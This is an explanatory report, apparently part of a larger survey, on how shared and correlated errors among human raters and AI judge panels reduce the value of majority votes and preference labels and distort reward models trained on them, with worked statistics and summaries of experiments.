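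Yang and Grenier reanalysed these experiments and two others, looking at questions that 40% to 60% of people answered correctly alone. In the three experiments where people voted in turn, groups that could see earlier votes formed two clusters, one mostly right and the other mostly wrong. The same group might have reached the opposite verdict if it had started again. A developer whose raters all share one chat room sees only one outcome for each comparison, and can't tell from the final vote how easily the raters could have reached the other.

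Their model also explains why Becker and colleagues found that influence helps groups that start out mostly right, while Frey and van de Rijt found that it made majorities less accurate on easier questions. Becker's participants all answered first and then revised at the same time, so a wrong answer could take over only if an unusually large share of the group began with it. When people vote in turn, one or two early mistakes may be enough. In the model, moderate influence helps majorities on easy questions if everyone revises together and harms them if people vote in turn. Both effects reverse on questions that most people get wrong alone. Very strong influence harms majorities on easy questions under either arrangement.

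What people see of other votes matters as well. Simoiu and colleagues asked 1,707 people on Mechanical Turk up to 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, and collected about 510,000 answers. They randomly assigned people to see nothing, the three most recent answers, three answers from the most confident people, or the consensus so far. On questions with a fixed set of answers, the most popular choice was right this often:

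| What people saw before answering | Questions the crowd got right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 71% |
| Consensus so far | 67% |

Only the fall to 67% was statistically significant. The first three people to answer each question never saw anyone else's answer, so some questions started with poor answers by chance. Simoiu and colleagues traced the fall to these bad starts. The crowd recovered from them when people saw recent or confident answers, but not when they saw the consensus.

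On numerical questions, seeing the consensus lowered the crowd's accuracy rank relative to individuals who had answered alone, from the 66th percentile to the 63rd, but it also reduced the crowd's average relative error from 22% to 19%.

### Answering alone, talking, then answering again

The strongest evidence that discussion can help comes from Ho and Yin's crowdwork experiments, in which everyone answered privately first. After two-minute chats, pairs made significantly fewer errors than people without a partner on dog photos, vehicle number plates and audio clips. Discussion also cut the share of dog photos that a large majority vote got wrong from about 20% to about 10%. It seems to have corrected some of the crowd's errors, which copying the majority would not have done.

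The pairs differed from the groups in the earlier experiments because two people who disagree have no majority to follow. Suppose that partners who already agree keep their answer, and that partners who disagree settle on the right answer with probability q. Accuracy after the conversation is then

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

If q is 50%, this equals p, so talking makes the pair agree without making either member more accurate on average. If only 40% of people label a photo correctly alone, a majority vote of many people after discussion will be right only if q is above 71%. The crowd corrected so many of its mistakes that people with the right answer probably won most of their disagreements on those photos.

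Every worker had a table of features that distinguish a Husky from a Malamute, so partners could test each other's answers by checking the photo for those features. Ho and Yin found that most conversations in the chat logs were constructive, with workers explaining their answers and saying how sure they were, and attribute most of the improvement to these conversations.

Another of their tasks was closer to preference labelling. Workers saw photos and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more of a certain nutrient, such as protein. Again, workers who discussed the meals made significantly fewer errors, in three experiments with 386, 432 and 334 workers. Ho and Yin caution that discussion might lead to groupthink in some other tasks.

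Expert feedback, rather than conversation, probably explains why Ho and Yin's workers did better on later solo tasks. In a follow-up experiment, all 494 workers received expert feedback, but only some had talked to a partner. On later solo tasks, the error rate was 27.3% for those who had talked and 22.7% for those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Expert feedback seems better than conversation for training raters to judge comparisons alone.

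Workers don't have to talk directly to benefit from each other's reasons. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) asked workers to answer alone, write a justification, read an argument for a different answer and then reconsider. Ho and Yin report that this greatly improved answer quality. Chang and colleagues (2017) used a similar procedure and also collected the arguments as guidelines for later workers. One advantage of this method is that workers can read an argument for a different answer without learning how many people chose it.

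### What decides the outcome

People who exchange reasons have a better chance of correcting a mistaken majority than people who exchange only answers. Raters who see only answers learn how many people disagree with them, which usually favours the majority, but a good reason may persuade people even if only one person knows it at first. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment in which groups that received both statistics and reasons made better estimates than groups that received only statistics. They also cite later work in which either kind of feedback was better than none.

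Hearing each other's reasons can also make raters less accurate. Simoiu and colleagues describe experiments by Koriat (2015) on perceptual and general-knowledge questions, in which group deliberation improved accuracy where individuals did better than chance and reduced it where they did worse. If most raters make a mistake for the same plausible reason, they have more chances to hear that reason in a discussion. For example, a rater who says "A is more detailed" may persuade the others even if half of A's details are false.

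The best protection against this is an answer that people can check. If one rater says that response B invents a statistic, the others can look it up, and the rater who found the error can win the argument however many people disagree. Frey and van de Rijt point to earlier research on problems that a whole group can solve if one member finds the solution and explains it. Many preference comparisons are harder to settle because nobody can look up, for example, whether a reply to a grieving user is too formal. Experiments on dog breeds therefore probably overstate how much discussion would help with such comparisons.

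Private answers before discussion also help, because they give the group several separate judgments to compare instead of one early judgment that others repeat. Becker and colleagues cite research by Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018) for the view that discussion tends to improve estimates if people form their opinions independently first. But private answers don't guarantee a better verdict between two options, because the initial majority can still grow even when it is wrong.

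Dominant speakers can remove most of the benefit of talking. Take two raters who are each right 83.9% of the time and err independently, so that they disagree on 27% of comparisons, and suppose they settle every disagreement in a meeting:

| How they settle disagreements | Label noise after the meeting | Agreement after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| The more forceful rater wins, whether right or wrong | 16.1% | 100% |
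| The right rater wins 80% of the time | 8.0% | 100% |

In the first row, the raters are equally accurate and forcefulness is unrelated to being right, so the meeting removes all the disagreement without reducing the noise. The worker who described bullying in GlobalLogic's consensus meetings may have been describing a similar situation. The agreed labels would look the same whether or not discussion had made them more accurate, and only gold items or another independent source could show the difference.

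Anonymity may weaken the influence of rank and personality. In the Delphi method, a moderator collects private answers, circulates them with reasons but without names, and asks people to reconsider. A 1999 review that Gürçay and colleagues cite found that Delphi did better than independent groups in 23 studies and tied in two, and did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied in two. People can still reveal who they are, for instance through how confident they sound.

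Even under good conditions, the result depends on how many raters were right before the discussion. Developers usually don't know this for a new comparison, and a large majority doesn't prove the comparison was easy. In the copying example, 80% of raters agree on each easier comparison and 60% on each harder one, so a developer who saw the private votes could guess which comparisons were more likely to be labeled wrongly. After several rounds of copying, both kinds would have large majorities, and the developer could no longer use the size of the majority to tell them apart.

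### When the target is a population's opinion

If the target answer is whatever most people in a population prefer, discussion can reduce label noise while losing information about the minority. Suppose 60% of the population prefers response A, and the raters are a representative sample. Private labels have 40% noise, because that share of raters prefers B. If each rater adopts the majority view of three others, 64.8% choose A and noise falls to 35.2%. The labels are now better for a developer who only wants to know which response most people prefer, but worse for one who wants to estimate how divided people are, because the true share preferring A is 60%.

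The gain in the first case also depends on the raters being representative, because discussion moves them towards their own majority view, which may differ from the population's. If 60% of the population prefers A but only 45% of the raters do, copying reduces support for A among the raters to 42.5%.

Early votes can create popularity as well as reveal it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) planted first votes at random in a large experiment on a website similar to Reddit. Because the planted votes were unrelated to the quality of the comments, any effect on later ratings must have come from influence. According to Simoiu and colleagues, the experiment found that the ratings people could see biased the ratings they gave, and that this herding was strong enough to affect collective outcomes.

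Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people download up to 48 unfamiliar songs. Some could see what earlier participants had chosen and others could not. Stronger social influence made the most popular songs more dominant and success harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. If preference labels behave in the same way, influence would do the most damage on comparisons between two reasonable responses, where a few early opinions could decide which one seems more popular.

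The reasons that help with factual questions can also cause problems here. If a rater changes sides after hearing a good argument against A, the new label may accurately describe that rater's new opinion, but it no longer represents people in the population who haven't heard the argument. A developer might legitimately prefer to know what people would think after careful discussion, but that is a different target, and measuring it would require a representative group of raters and a fair presentation of the arguments on each side.

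Whether discussion makes labels more accurate also depends on the question raters are asked. Other people's answers are not evidence about which response a rater personally prefers. If raters are instead asked which response most people would prefer, a colleague's own preference is useful evidence, so sharing preferences could make each rater's guess more accurate. But if many raters consult the same few colleagues, those colleagues' tastes will be counted many times.

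## How much a majority vote is worth when votes are correlated

Developers who collect several labels per comparison often train the reward model on the majority's choice, because a vote can cancel individual mistakes. If five raters are each right 75% of the time, their majority could be right 90% of the time or slightly less often than one rater alone, depending on how often they make mistakes on the same comparisons.

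### Condorcet's theorem and where it needs independence

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result about majority votes in 1785. It concerns an odd number of people, n, who choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each person is right with the same probability p, above 50%, and their votes are independent, the majority's accuracy rises with n and approaches 100%. When p is 75%, the majority is right 84.4% of the time with three people voting, 89.6% with five and 98.3% with 15.

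The approach to 100% depends on the share of raters who are right on a comparison. On average this share is p. If any two raters have an error correlation of ρ, its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + ρp(1 − p)(n − 1)/n

If votes are independent, ρ is zero and the second term disappears. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the share of right votes approaches p and the majority is right. If ρ is positive, the second term approaches ρp(1 − p), so the share keeps varying from one comparison to the next however many people vote, and it may fall below half on some comparisons.

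Condorcet's other claim, that a larger group always does better, also depends on independence. Two extra raters can change the verdict only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both newcomers side with the minority. If votes are independent, each newcomer is right 75% of the time even on these close comparisons, so they correct more verdicts than they spoil. But a close vote may mean the comparison is hard, and then the newcomers could easily be wrong more often than right.

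### Five raters who sometimes repeat one person's view

Suppose that on 30% of comparisons, easy and hard alike, all five raters repeat one person's view, perhaps because someone posts an answer in the chat room before the others have labelled. On the remaining 70% they vote independently. Each rater is still right 75% of the time. Any two raters give the same person's answer 30% of the time and unrelated answers otherwise, so ρ is 0.3. The majority is right with probability

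0.7 × 89.6% + 0.3 × 75% = 85.3%

Adding raters can help only on the 70% of comparisons where people vote independently. If the majority were always right on those, overall accuracy would be 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 75% = 92.5%, which is the upper limit however many raters are added.

Copying also makes unanimous votes misleading. If all five raters were independent, a unanimous vote would be right 99.6% of the time. With copying, it is right only 83.8% of the time. The majority in a split vote is right more often, 86.5% of the time, because a split shows that the raters didn't all copy. A developer who kept only the unanimous comparisons would discard the more reliable ones.

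### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated votes in hand. The variance above can be rewritten as p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the five raters, m is 5/2.2, or 2.27. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, which is 3.33 here. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk used the same formula to calculate that 1,000 clustered raters could be worth 48 independent ones.

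This number is useful for estimating an average. Suppose a developer measures the raters' accuracy on 100 gold items with five labels each. If the 500 labels were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 percentage points. With a ρ of 0.3, it would be 2.9 points, the same as for 227 independent labels.

The effective number of votes doesn't give the accuracy of a majority. The five raters have only 2.27 effective votes, but their majority is right 85.3% of the time, compared with 75% for one independent rater and 84.4% for a majority of three. A huge group would reach 92.5%, which is better than five independent raters, even though its effective number of votes can't exceed 3.33. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, derive the same formula and ceiling for AI judges and warn that the result does not predict majority accuracy.

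The two measures differ because only the variance depends on the margin of a wrong vote. A 5–0 vote for the wrong response adds much more to the variance than a 3–2 vote for it, but both give the same wrong verdict. Copying produces many 5–0 mistakes, so it reduces the precision of an average more than it reduces the accuracy of a majority vote.

### Why ρ alone doesn't determine the majority's accuracy

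In every row below, each rater is right 75% of the time. In every row but the first, ρ is 0.3.

| What links the raters' errors | Majority of five is right | Majority of a huge group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.6% | 100% |
| All repeat one person on 30% of comparisons | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Difficulty: 91.1% accuracy on 69% of comparisons, 40% on the rest | 78.1% | 68.5% |
| Difficulty: 98.7% accuracy on half of comparisons, 51.3% on the rest | 76.2% | 100% |
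| Equal correlation between pairs and no further dependence | 73.8% | Impossible at this ρ |

Raters in the two difficulty rows never influence each other. A very large vote picks whichever response most raters favour, so it is always right where raters are 51.3% accurate, though this takes thousands of votes, and always wrong where they are 40% accurate. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) states more generally that individual accuracy and pairwise correlations don't determine the full pattern of votes, and that patterns with the same correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

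The last row uses a model from Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*. All jurors are equally accurate, every pair has the same correlation, and there is no additional dependence among three or more jurors. For five raters, the majority's accuracy is

(accuracy if independent) − 60ρp²(1 − p)²(p − ½)

With p at 75%, the majority is less accurate than a single rater once ρ exceeds 0.28. Wrong votes are no more common than in the copying example, but here exactly three raters are wrong on 17.6% of comparisons, compared with 6.2% with copying. Three is the smallest number of wrong votes that can make the majority wrong, so the majority is wrong more often here.

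In this model, enlarging a correlated jury can make it less accurate. However, the model allows only weak correlation in large groups, because ρ cannot exceed 2/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five raters and 0.02 for 101. Kaniovski and Zaigraev therefore recommend the model for committees rather than electorates.

They also let jurors learn over time while growing consensus makes each one less accurate. With their baseline settings, juries of three or five eventually do worse than one person learning alone, while juries of seven or more can do better. These settings are assumptions, so the result is no reason to prefer seven raters, but it shows how a majority vote could help a team at first and then stop helping as its members come to think alike.

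Copying can also do more harm to a small vote when ρ is lower. Suppose one of the five raters is an opinion leader, and each of the other four copies the leader 30% of the time, independently of the others. The correlation is 0.3 between the leader and each follower but only 0.09 between two followers, so ρ averages 0.17. The majority is right 82.4% of the time, less often than when all five copied at once and ρ was 0.3.

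A huge group with such a leader would nearly always be right, because even when the leader is wrong, 52.5% of followers (0.7 × 75%) choose the correct response. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in *Jury Theorems* that this holds only if followers copy the leader with a probability below 1 − 1/(2p), or one third for raters who are right 75% of the time. Above that, a huge group's majority vote matches the leader's answer and is right 75% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that no single ρ describes a group with an opinion leader, and instead derives a guarantee from the largest correlation between any two members.

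### How much correlation a large vote can tolerate

Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still beat its average member when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation is low enough. A limit of this kind follows from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity falls far below its average. The majority is at least as accurate as one rater whenever the effective number of votes is at least

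(p / (p − ½))²

For raters who are right 75% of the time, that is nine votes. Since the effective number of votes can't exceed 1/ρ, even a huge group needs a ρ below about 0.11 to reach nine. Raters who are right 60% of the time need 36 effective votes and a ρ below 0.028. Correlation is therefore most dangerous on tasks where raters do only slightly better than chance, which is also where a developer has most reason to collect extra votes.

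This guarantee is conservative, since five independent raters don't meet its condition even though their majority is much more accurate than one rater. But when the condition isn't met, the result can be very poor. If p is 75% and ρ is 0.3, a majority vote among very many raters could be right as little as 53% of the time. This happens if raters are just below 50% accurate on almost half the comparisons and 97.5% accurate on the rest.

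Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general result that also covers choices among many options and estimates of numbers. As the group grows, a majority's accuracy in a two-way choice approaches 100% if each voter beats chance by some fixed margin and the average covariance between voters' errors falls to zero. Covariance is correlation before dividing by the size of the errors. Some pairs of voters can stay strongly correlated, as long as their share of all pairs shrinks toward zero.

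Pivato applies this to social networks. If people's errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts, the condition holds as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the group. Suppose the 40 raters in the project use eight separate chat rooms of five, with a ρ of 0.3 inside each room and zero between rooms. The average ρ over all pairs is 0.03, and the 40 raters are worth 18.2 votes. If all 40 shared one room with a ρ of 0.3, they would be worth 3.1. Doubling the number of five-person rooms would raise the total from 18.2 to 36.4 votes, while doubling the size of the single room would raise it only from 3.1 to 3.2.

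The Mechanical Turk network that Yin and colleagues mapped had only about one link per worker on average, but it may still fail this standard because many workers without links read forums. Pivato also shows that a group can deliberate and still satisfy the condition if no individual has too much influence, but the writer of a popular post may well have too much.

These results concern very large groups and don't show how accurate a vote of three or five will be. Low average covariance isn't strictly necessary for a large group's majority to be right. In the table, one kind of difficulty gives a ρ of 0.3 at any group size, but the majority vote of a huge group is still always right. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, look for both necessary conditions and sufficient conditions.

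### Voting in subgroups

If raters' votes are correlated within chat rooms but not between them, it can help to have the raters in each room reach a verdict and then take the majority of those verdicts. Pivato credits this idea to Owen, who argued in 1986 that an indirect vote, like an electoral college, could be more reliable than a direct one.

Suppose there are three rooms of five raters, and each room behaves like the five raters above. In each room, independently of the others, everyone repeats one person's view on 30% of comparisons.

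| | Direct majority of 15 | Majority of three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Raters copy within rooms | 91.8% | 94.1% |
| All 15 raters are independent | 98.3% | 97.0% |

When raters copy each other, one person's mistake can get five votes in a direct vote but only one in an indirect vote. When they don't, the indirect vote does slightly worse because it ignores the size of each room's majority. A developer should therefore check whether raters in the same room make the same mistakes before counting votes by room. Neither method would help if a mistaken rule of thumb had reached all three rooms.

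### Common causes

Raters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes when something influences all of them, such as misleading evidence that they all see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls these influences common causes, and they break Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent.

Raters who work alone may err independently on a single comparison if its instructions and all other common causes are held fixed. But Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this creates a problem with accuracy. Raters who are right 75% of the time over all comparisons will still be no better than chance on some of them. If a response contains a convincing false claim, for example, most raters may choose that response. Condorcet's theorem needs both independence and accuracy above 50%, and common causes usually prevent both from holding at once.

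Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is a theorem that assumes less about raters' accuracy. Raters can be worse than chance on some problems, as long as accuracy above 50% by any given margin is at least as common as accuracy below 50% by the same margin. For example, 70% accuracy must be at least as common as 30%. A larger group is then still at least as accurate as a smaller one, but as the group grows, its accuracy approaches a limit that is usually below 100%. The limit is the share of problems on which individuals do better than chance, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance. This is why a very large vote in the earlier example was right on 70% of comparisons, the share that most raters judged correctly.

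Whether more votes help depends on how the target answer is defined. Suppose the target is whichever response most people in a population prefer, and the raters are a random sample who label their own preferences without consulting each other. More than half the population prefers the target response by definition, so each rater has a better than even chance of matching it on every comparison (leaving aside exact ties). Condorcet's conclusion then holds, and a large enough private vote will find the population's favourite. If the target comes from written guidelines, most raters may be wrong on a given comparison, so more votes may not help.

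Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that deliberation need not harm a vote by making people less independent. If raters share evidence, it becomes one of the common causes of their votes. The votes can still be independent once that evidence is held fixed, and ideally they will be more accurate. But this argument doesn't cover raters who copy an answer, because one vote then directly changes another. Shared evidence can also make raters less accurate if it is misleading.

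### Panels of AI judges

Two papers from 2026 measured correlated errors among AI models that judge text without talking to each other. Developers often use panels of these models instead of human raters, hoping that different models will make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three datasets of questions about language. In two, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, the judge picks the better of two explanations. Each dataset has 100 human answers per question, and Kohli treated the most common one as correct. The judges also compared pairs of AI responses from RewardBench, a test with known correct answers. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of the four sources:

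| Task | Mean ρ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, first dataset | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, second dataset | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Better explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

This comparison unfairly favors the best judge, because a developer would need correct answers to identify it. To see what independent voting would achieve, Kohli also built a null model, which simulated the same judges without the correlation. It used each judge's pattern of errors, measured separately on questions where people disagreed little, moderately or a lot. On the first dataset, the simulated panel was right 94.0% of the time, 22 points more than the real one. On the other tasks, the gap was 7 to 14 points.

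To test whether shared difficulty could explain the correlation, Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement. This kept each judge's error rate but broke any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation on the first dataset fell from 0.391 to about 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to the original figure. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the correlation. Some questions could still be easy for people and hard for every model, and this test would count their effect as excess correlation.

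Hossain and colleagues studied ten judges, made from five openly available models, each given two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs of responses from a newer version of RewardBench, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.206, so the ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. On two other preference datasets, the same judges were worth 3.36 and 2.89.

Hossain and colleagues compared two statistical tests of whether judges preferred one set of responses to another. The first treated all 1,000 votes on 100 pairs as independent, and the second treated each pair as a single observation. For one category of questions, the first test found a significant difference in 79% of repeated samples and the second in 52%. In 28% of samples, only the first test found a difference. For two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of samples, so ignoring correlation doesn't always change the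 conclusion.

Their results also show that the effective number of votes predicts majority accuracy poorly. On 400 pairs, the ten open models were worth 3.75 votes, but their majority was right only 60.3% of the time, counting ties as wrong. Three more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth just 1.41 votes because they tended to make the same mistakes, but they made so few that their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

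In another experiment, measured correlation fell as the majority became less reliable. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on up to 20% of pairs. They chose pairs where the judges most swayed by the order of the responses strongly supported the answer that the reversal would make wrong. As the share of reversed answers rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A developer who looked only at correlation would have thought the panel was becoming more independent.

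### What the AI panels imply for human raters

The AI panels also show that a high ρ doesn't prove that raters talked. But their figures are not estimates for people, because models from different companies may learn from much of the same text, while human raters draw on different experiences.

In Kohli's rough human comparison, ten labels per question, drawn at random from the 100 available, were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. This probably understates how often people make the same mistakes, because the most common human answer counted as correct even when most people were wrong. Drawing labels from a pool also hides any correlation between particular people, such as two annotators who knew each other. The three-rater vote in OpenAI's summarisation project, where raters shared a chat room, also suggested a fairly low ρ, but only under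 strong assumptions.

A developer with gold items can avoid these assumptions by measuring how often the majority is right. With five labels per item, independent raters who are each right 75% of the time would be expected to produce a correct majority on 89.6% of items. A measured majority accuracy of 85% on 400 gold items would have a standard error of 1.8 points, small enough to distinguish it from 89.6%.

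## What shared errors do to a reward model

Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, which is too few for a majority vote. In such a dataset, the damage comes from errors that many raters repeat across different comparisons, because a reward model learns from all the comparisons together.

A simple reward model scores a response by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues show that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such scores is logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses being compared. If length is a feature, its single weight has to fit every comparison in the dataset. One careless label barely changes that weight, but thousands of labels that favour the longer response can change it a lot.

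### Random slips and a shared rule

Suppose each comparison in a large set pairs a short response A with a long response B and has one label. If every label recorded the rater's true preference, 60% would favor A. Now suppose that 15% of the labels change.

Suppose 60 of every 100 labels would favor A if raters made no errors, and raters get 15% of labels wrong. If they slip at random, nine labels move from A to B and six move from B to A, which leaves 57 for A. If they instead pick up a rule of thumb in a chat room, such as "when in doubt, take the longer one", and B is longer, all 15 wrong labels move from A to B, which leaves 45 for A.

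| | Labels for A | Fitted reward gap (A minus B) | Chance that A leads with 101 labels | Chance that A leads with 1,001 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 60% | 0.41 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 15% random slips | 57% | 0.28 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 15% moved to B by a shared rule | 45% | −0.20 | 16% | Under 0.1% |

If a share p of people prefer A and a share e of labels flip at random, the share of labels for A is

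½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

This stays above half whenever p does, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. So random errors shrink the reward gap without reversing it, and more data still recovers the right order. The shared rule reverses the order once it moves more than 10 points, and more data then strengthens the evidence for that reversed order.

A shared rule can also reward length without mentioning it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that reward models struggle to separate features that nearly always occur together. If the longer response in a dataset is almost always the more thorough one, a preference for thoroughness and a preference for length produce nearly the same labels. The difference matters when the policy starts to write long answers with little content.

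Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also describe a shared error that can arise even if raters never talk to each other. When users judge answers to their own prompts, medical experts may ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer them. A reward model could then learn that people in general want jargon on those topics.

### Experiments with deliberately damaged labels

Reward models are fairly robust to random errors. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly swapped chosen and rejected responses in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. With 30% of labels swapped, 13 of the 16 models kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% without crossing it, much as random errors shrank the gap in the example above.

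*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated labels, and random Bradley–Terry noise made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless choice. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that a developer needs extra samples to average out such noise.

However, accuracy can understate the harm done by wrong labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce the trained model's win rate in answer comparisons by 30%.

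The closest thing to a test of random and structured errors at equal rates comes from Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, and swapped 30% of the labels in three ways. For the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, Wu then counted how often the damaged version preferred a different response from the clean version:

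- With random swaps, it did so on 20% of test comparisons.
- When Wu swapped the comparisons with the largest reward margins, it did so on 23%.
- When Wu swapped those with the smallest margins, it did so on 40%, almost as often as when Wu swapped half of all labels at random (44%).

A likely reason is that the random swaps left most labels on close comparisons intact, while the targeted swaps reversed all of them, so the model learned a consistent but wrong pattern. This matters for raters who talk because they are most likely to use a rule of thumb on close comparisons.

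But mistakes on close comparisons aren't always the most damaging. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on computer-generated preferences between clips of movement. On one task, they flipped about a quarter of the labels, choosing the pairs of clips whose true rewards differed most. The robot then earned 9% of what it earned when trained on the true reward. Under the strongest random noise they tested, which mostly affected close comparisons, it earned 79%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap, but they show that the damage depends on more than the share of wrong labels.

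Bukharin and colleagues also simulated a shared rule, with all raters judging a clip mainly by its last moments. At its strongest, this rule lowered the same robot's return to 69%. They set the strength of each kind of noise with a different parameter, so this figure doesn't show whether a shared rule does more harm than random noise at the same rate.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares two kinds of noise at equal rates, from 25% to 100% of labels. One is called "systematic shift", but it moves a rating one step up or down with equal probability, so the errors have no common direction. A single step also can't reverse a preference between two responses.

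None of these experiments compares random label flips in language data with the same rate of flips that always favour one feature. A researcher could test this cheaply by swapping 15% of a public dataset's labels at random in one copy and, in another, swapping the same number only where the shorter response had won. People who had no part in the original labelling could then judge which of the reward models trained on each copy chose better responses.

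### How many labels a clustered dataset is worth

Shared habits can also reduce precision without causing bias. Suppose some groups of raters lean towards long responses and others lean equally far towards short ones. Their habits cancel out on average, but labels from the same group are correlated, so they give a less precise estimate of the weight on length than the same number of independent labels would.

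Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)c

Here m is the number of labels in each cluster and c is the correlation between two labels in the same cluster. The effective number of labels is the number of labels divided by D. The formula has the same form as the one for effective votes, but it applies to labels on different comparisons.

The 40-rater project has 30,000 comparisons with one label each. If c is 0.01, the results are:

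| Labels clustered by | Labels per cluster | D | Effective labels | Standard error of the share choosing the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all independent) | 1 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.3 points |
| 40 raters | 750 | 8.5 | About 3,500 | 0.8 points |
| Eight discussion groups | 3,750 | 38.5 | About 780 | 1.8 points |
| Four discussion groups | 7,500 | 76 | About 400 | 2.5 points |

More labels from the same four groups would hardly help, because the effective number of labels can't exceed 400, the number of clusters divided by c. With 40 independent raters, the limit is 4,000.

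The assumed value of c corresponds to clusters whose rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average of 50%. That much variation is plausible for individual raters, but for groups it assumes that talking has given all members of each group the same habit. If raters in groups of ten did not talk, the group averages would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, c would be about 0.001, and the four groups would again be worth about 3,500 labels. Grouping raters therefore reduces the value of their labels only when it makes the members more alike.

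The figure of 400 applies only to a single quantity that all the labels help estimate, such as the weight on length. In other respects, the reward model may have learned more than it would from 400 labels. Suppose 300 of the comparisons are about tax advice, and the developer wants to know how often raters prefer answers that recommend an accountant. Each of the four groups has about 75 of these comparisons, so with the same c, D is only 1.74 and the 300 labels are worth about 172.

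Correlated comparisons can also make a reward model overfit during training, as happened with InstructGPT when its ranking data was shuffled. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so a single pass through the shuffled data could use that response in eight separate updates, and Ouyang and colleagues had found that repeated data caused overfitting.

When they grouped the comparisons by prompt, they also averaged the losses within each group, so a ranking of nine responses counted no more than a ranking of four. The change greatly improved accuracy on validation data.

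### Why validation can hide the problem

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with labels held out of training. If those labels come from the same raters, they may contain the same errors.

Suppose the reward model picks the target answer 80% of the time and the test labels are also 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the model and the labels agree on 68% of comparisons, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the model and the labels agree on 77.6%. The measured accuracy rises by almost 10 points although the reward model is no better.

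This can also lead a developer to choose the worse model. A reward model that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the test labels, agrees with the labels on only 74% of comparisons. It would score lower than the model that is right 80% of the time but has learned the raters' mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues partly checked for this when they developed InstructGPT. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the preferences of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy (± 0.9 points), compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for labellers in the training groups. The 2.8-point difference suggests that the models learned only a little that was specific to the training labellers.

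The test detects only habits that differ between the five groups, not those common to all of them. These labellers had all passed the same screening test, read the same instructions and used the same chat room. If a mistaken rule had reached everyone, it would have raised both figures. A stronger test would use labels from people outside the project who had never seen its messages.

New labels can considerably change the measured accuracy of reward models. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each comparison in Anthropic's dataset four times, ignoring the original labels. They kept comparisons on which it gave the same answer at least three times, and removed toxic or unusable ones. Ten reward models that other researchers had used scored between 46% and 80% accuracy on the cleaned version of the main test set.

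The reward model Beaver-7B agreed with GPT-4's labels on only 25% of one set of helpfulness comparisons. Random training noise alone would push agreement towards 50%, so a score this low means the model consistently favoured the responses GPT-4 rejected. Its developers may have trained it for a different goal, and GPT-4 has its own biases, so its labels aren't always correct. Still, when the researchers trained a language model with each of four reward models, Beaver-7B gave the worst results on all three test sets.

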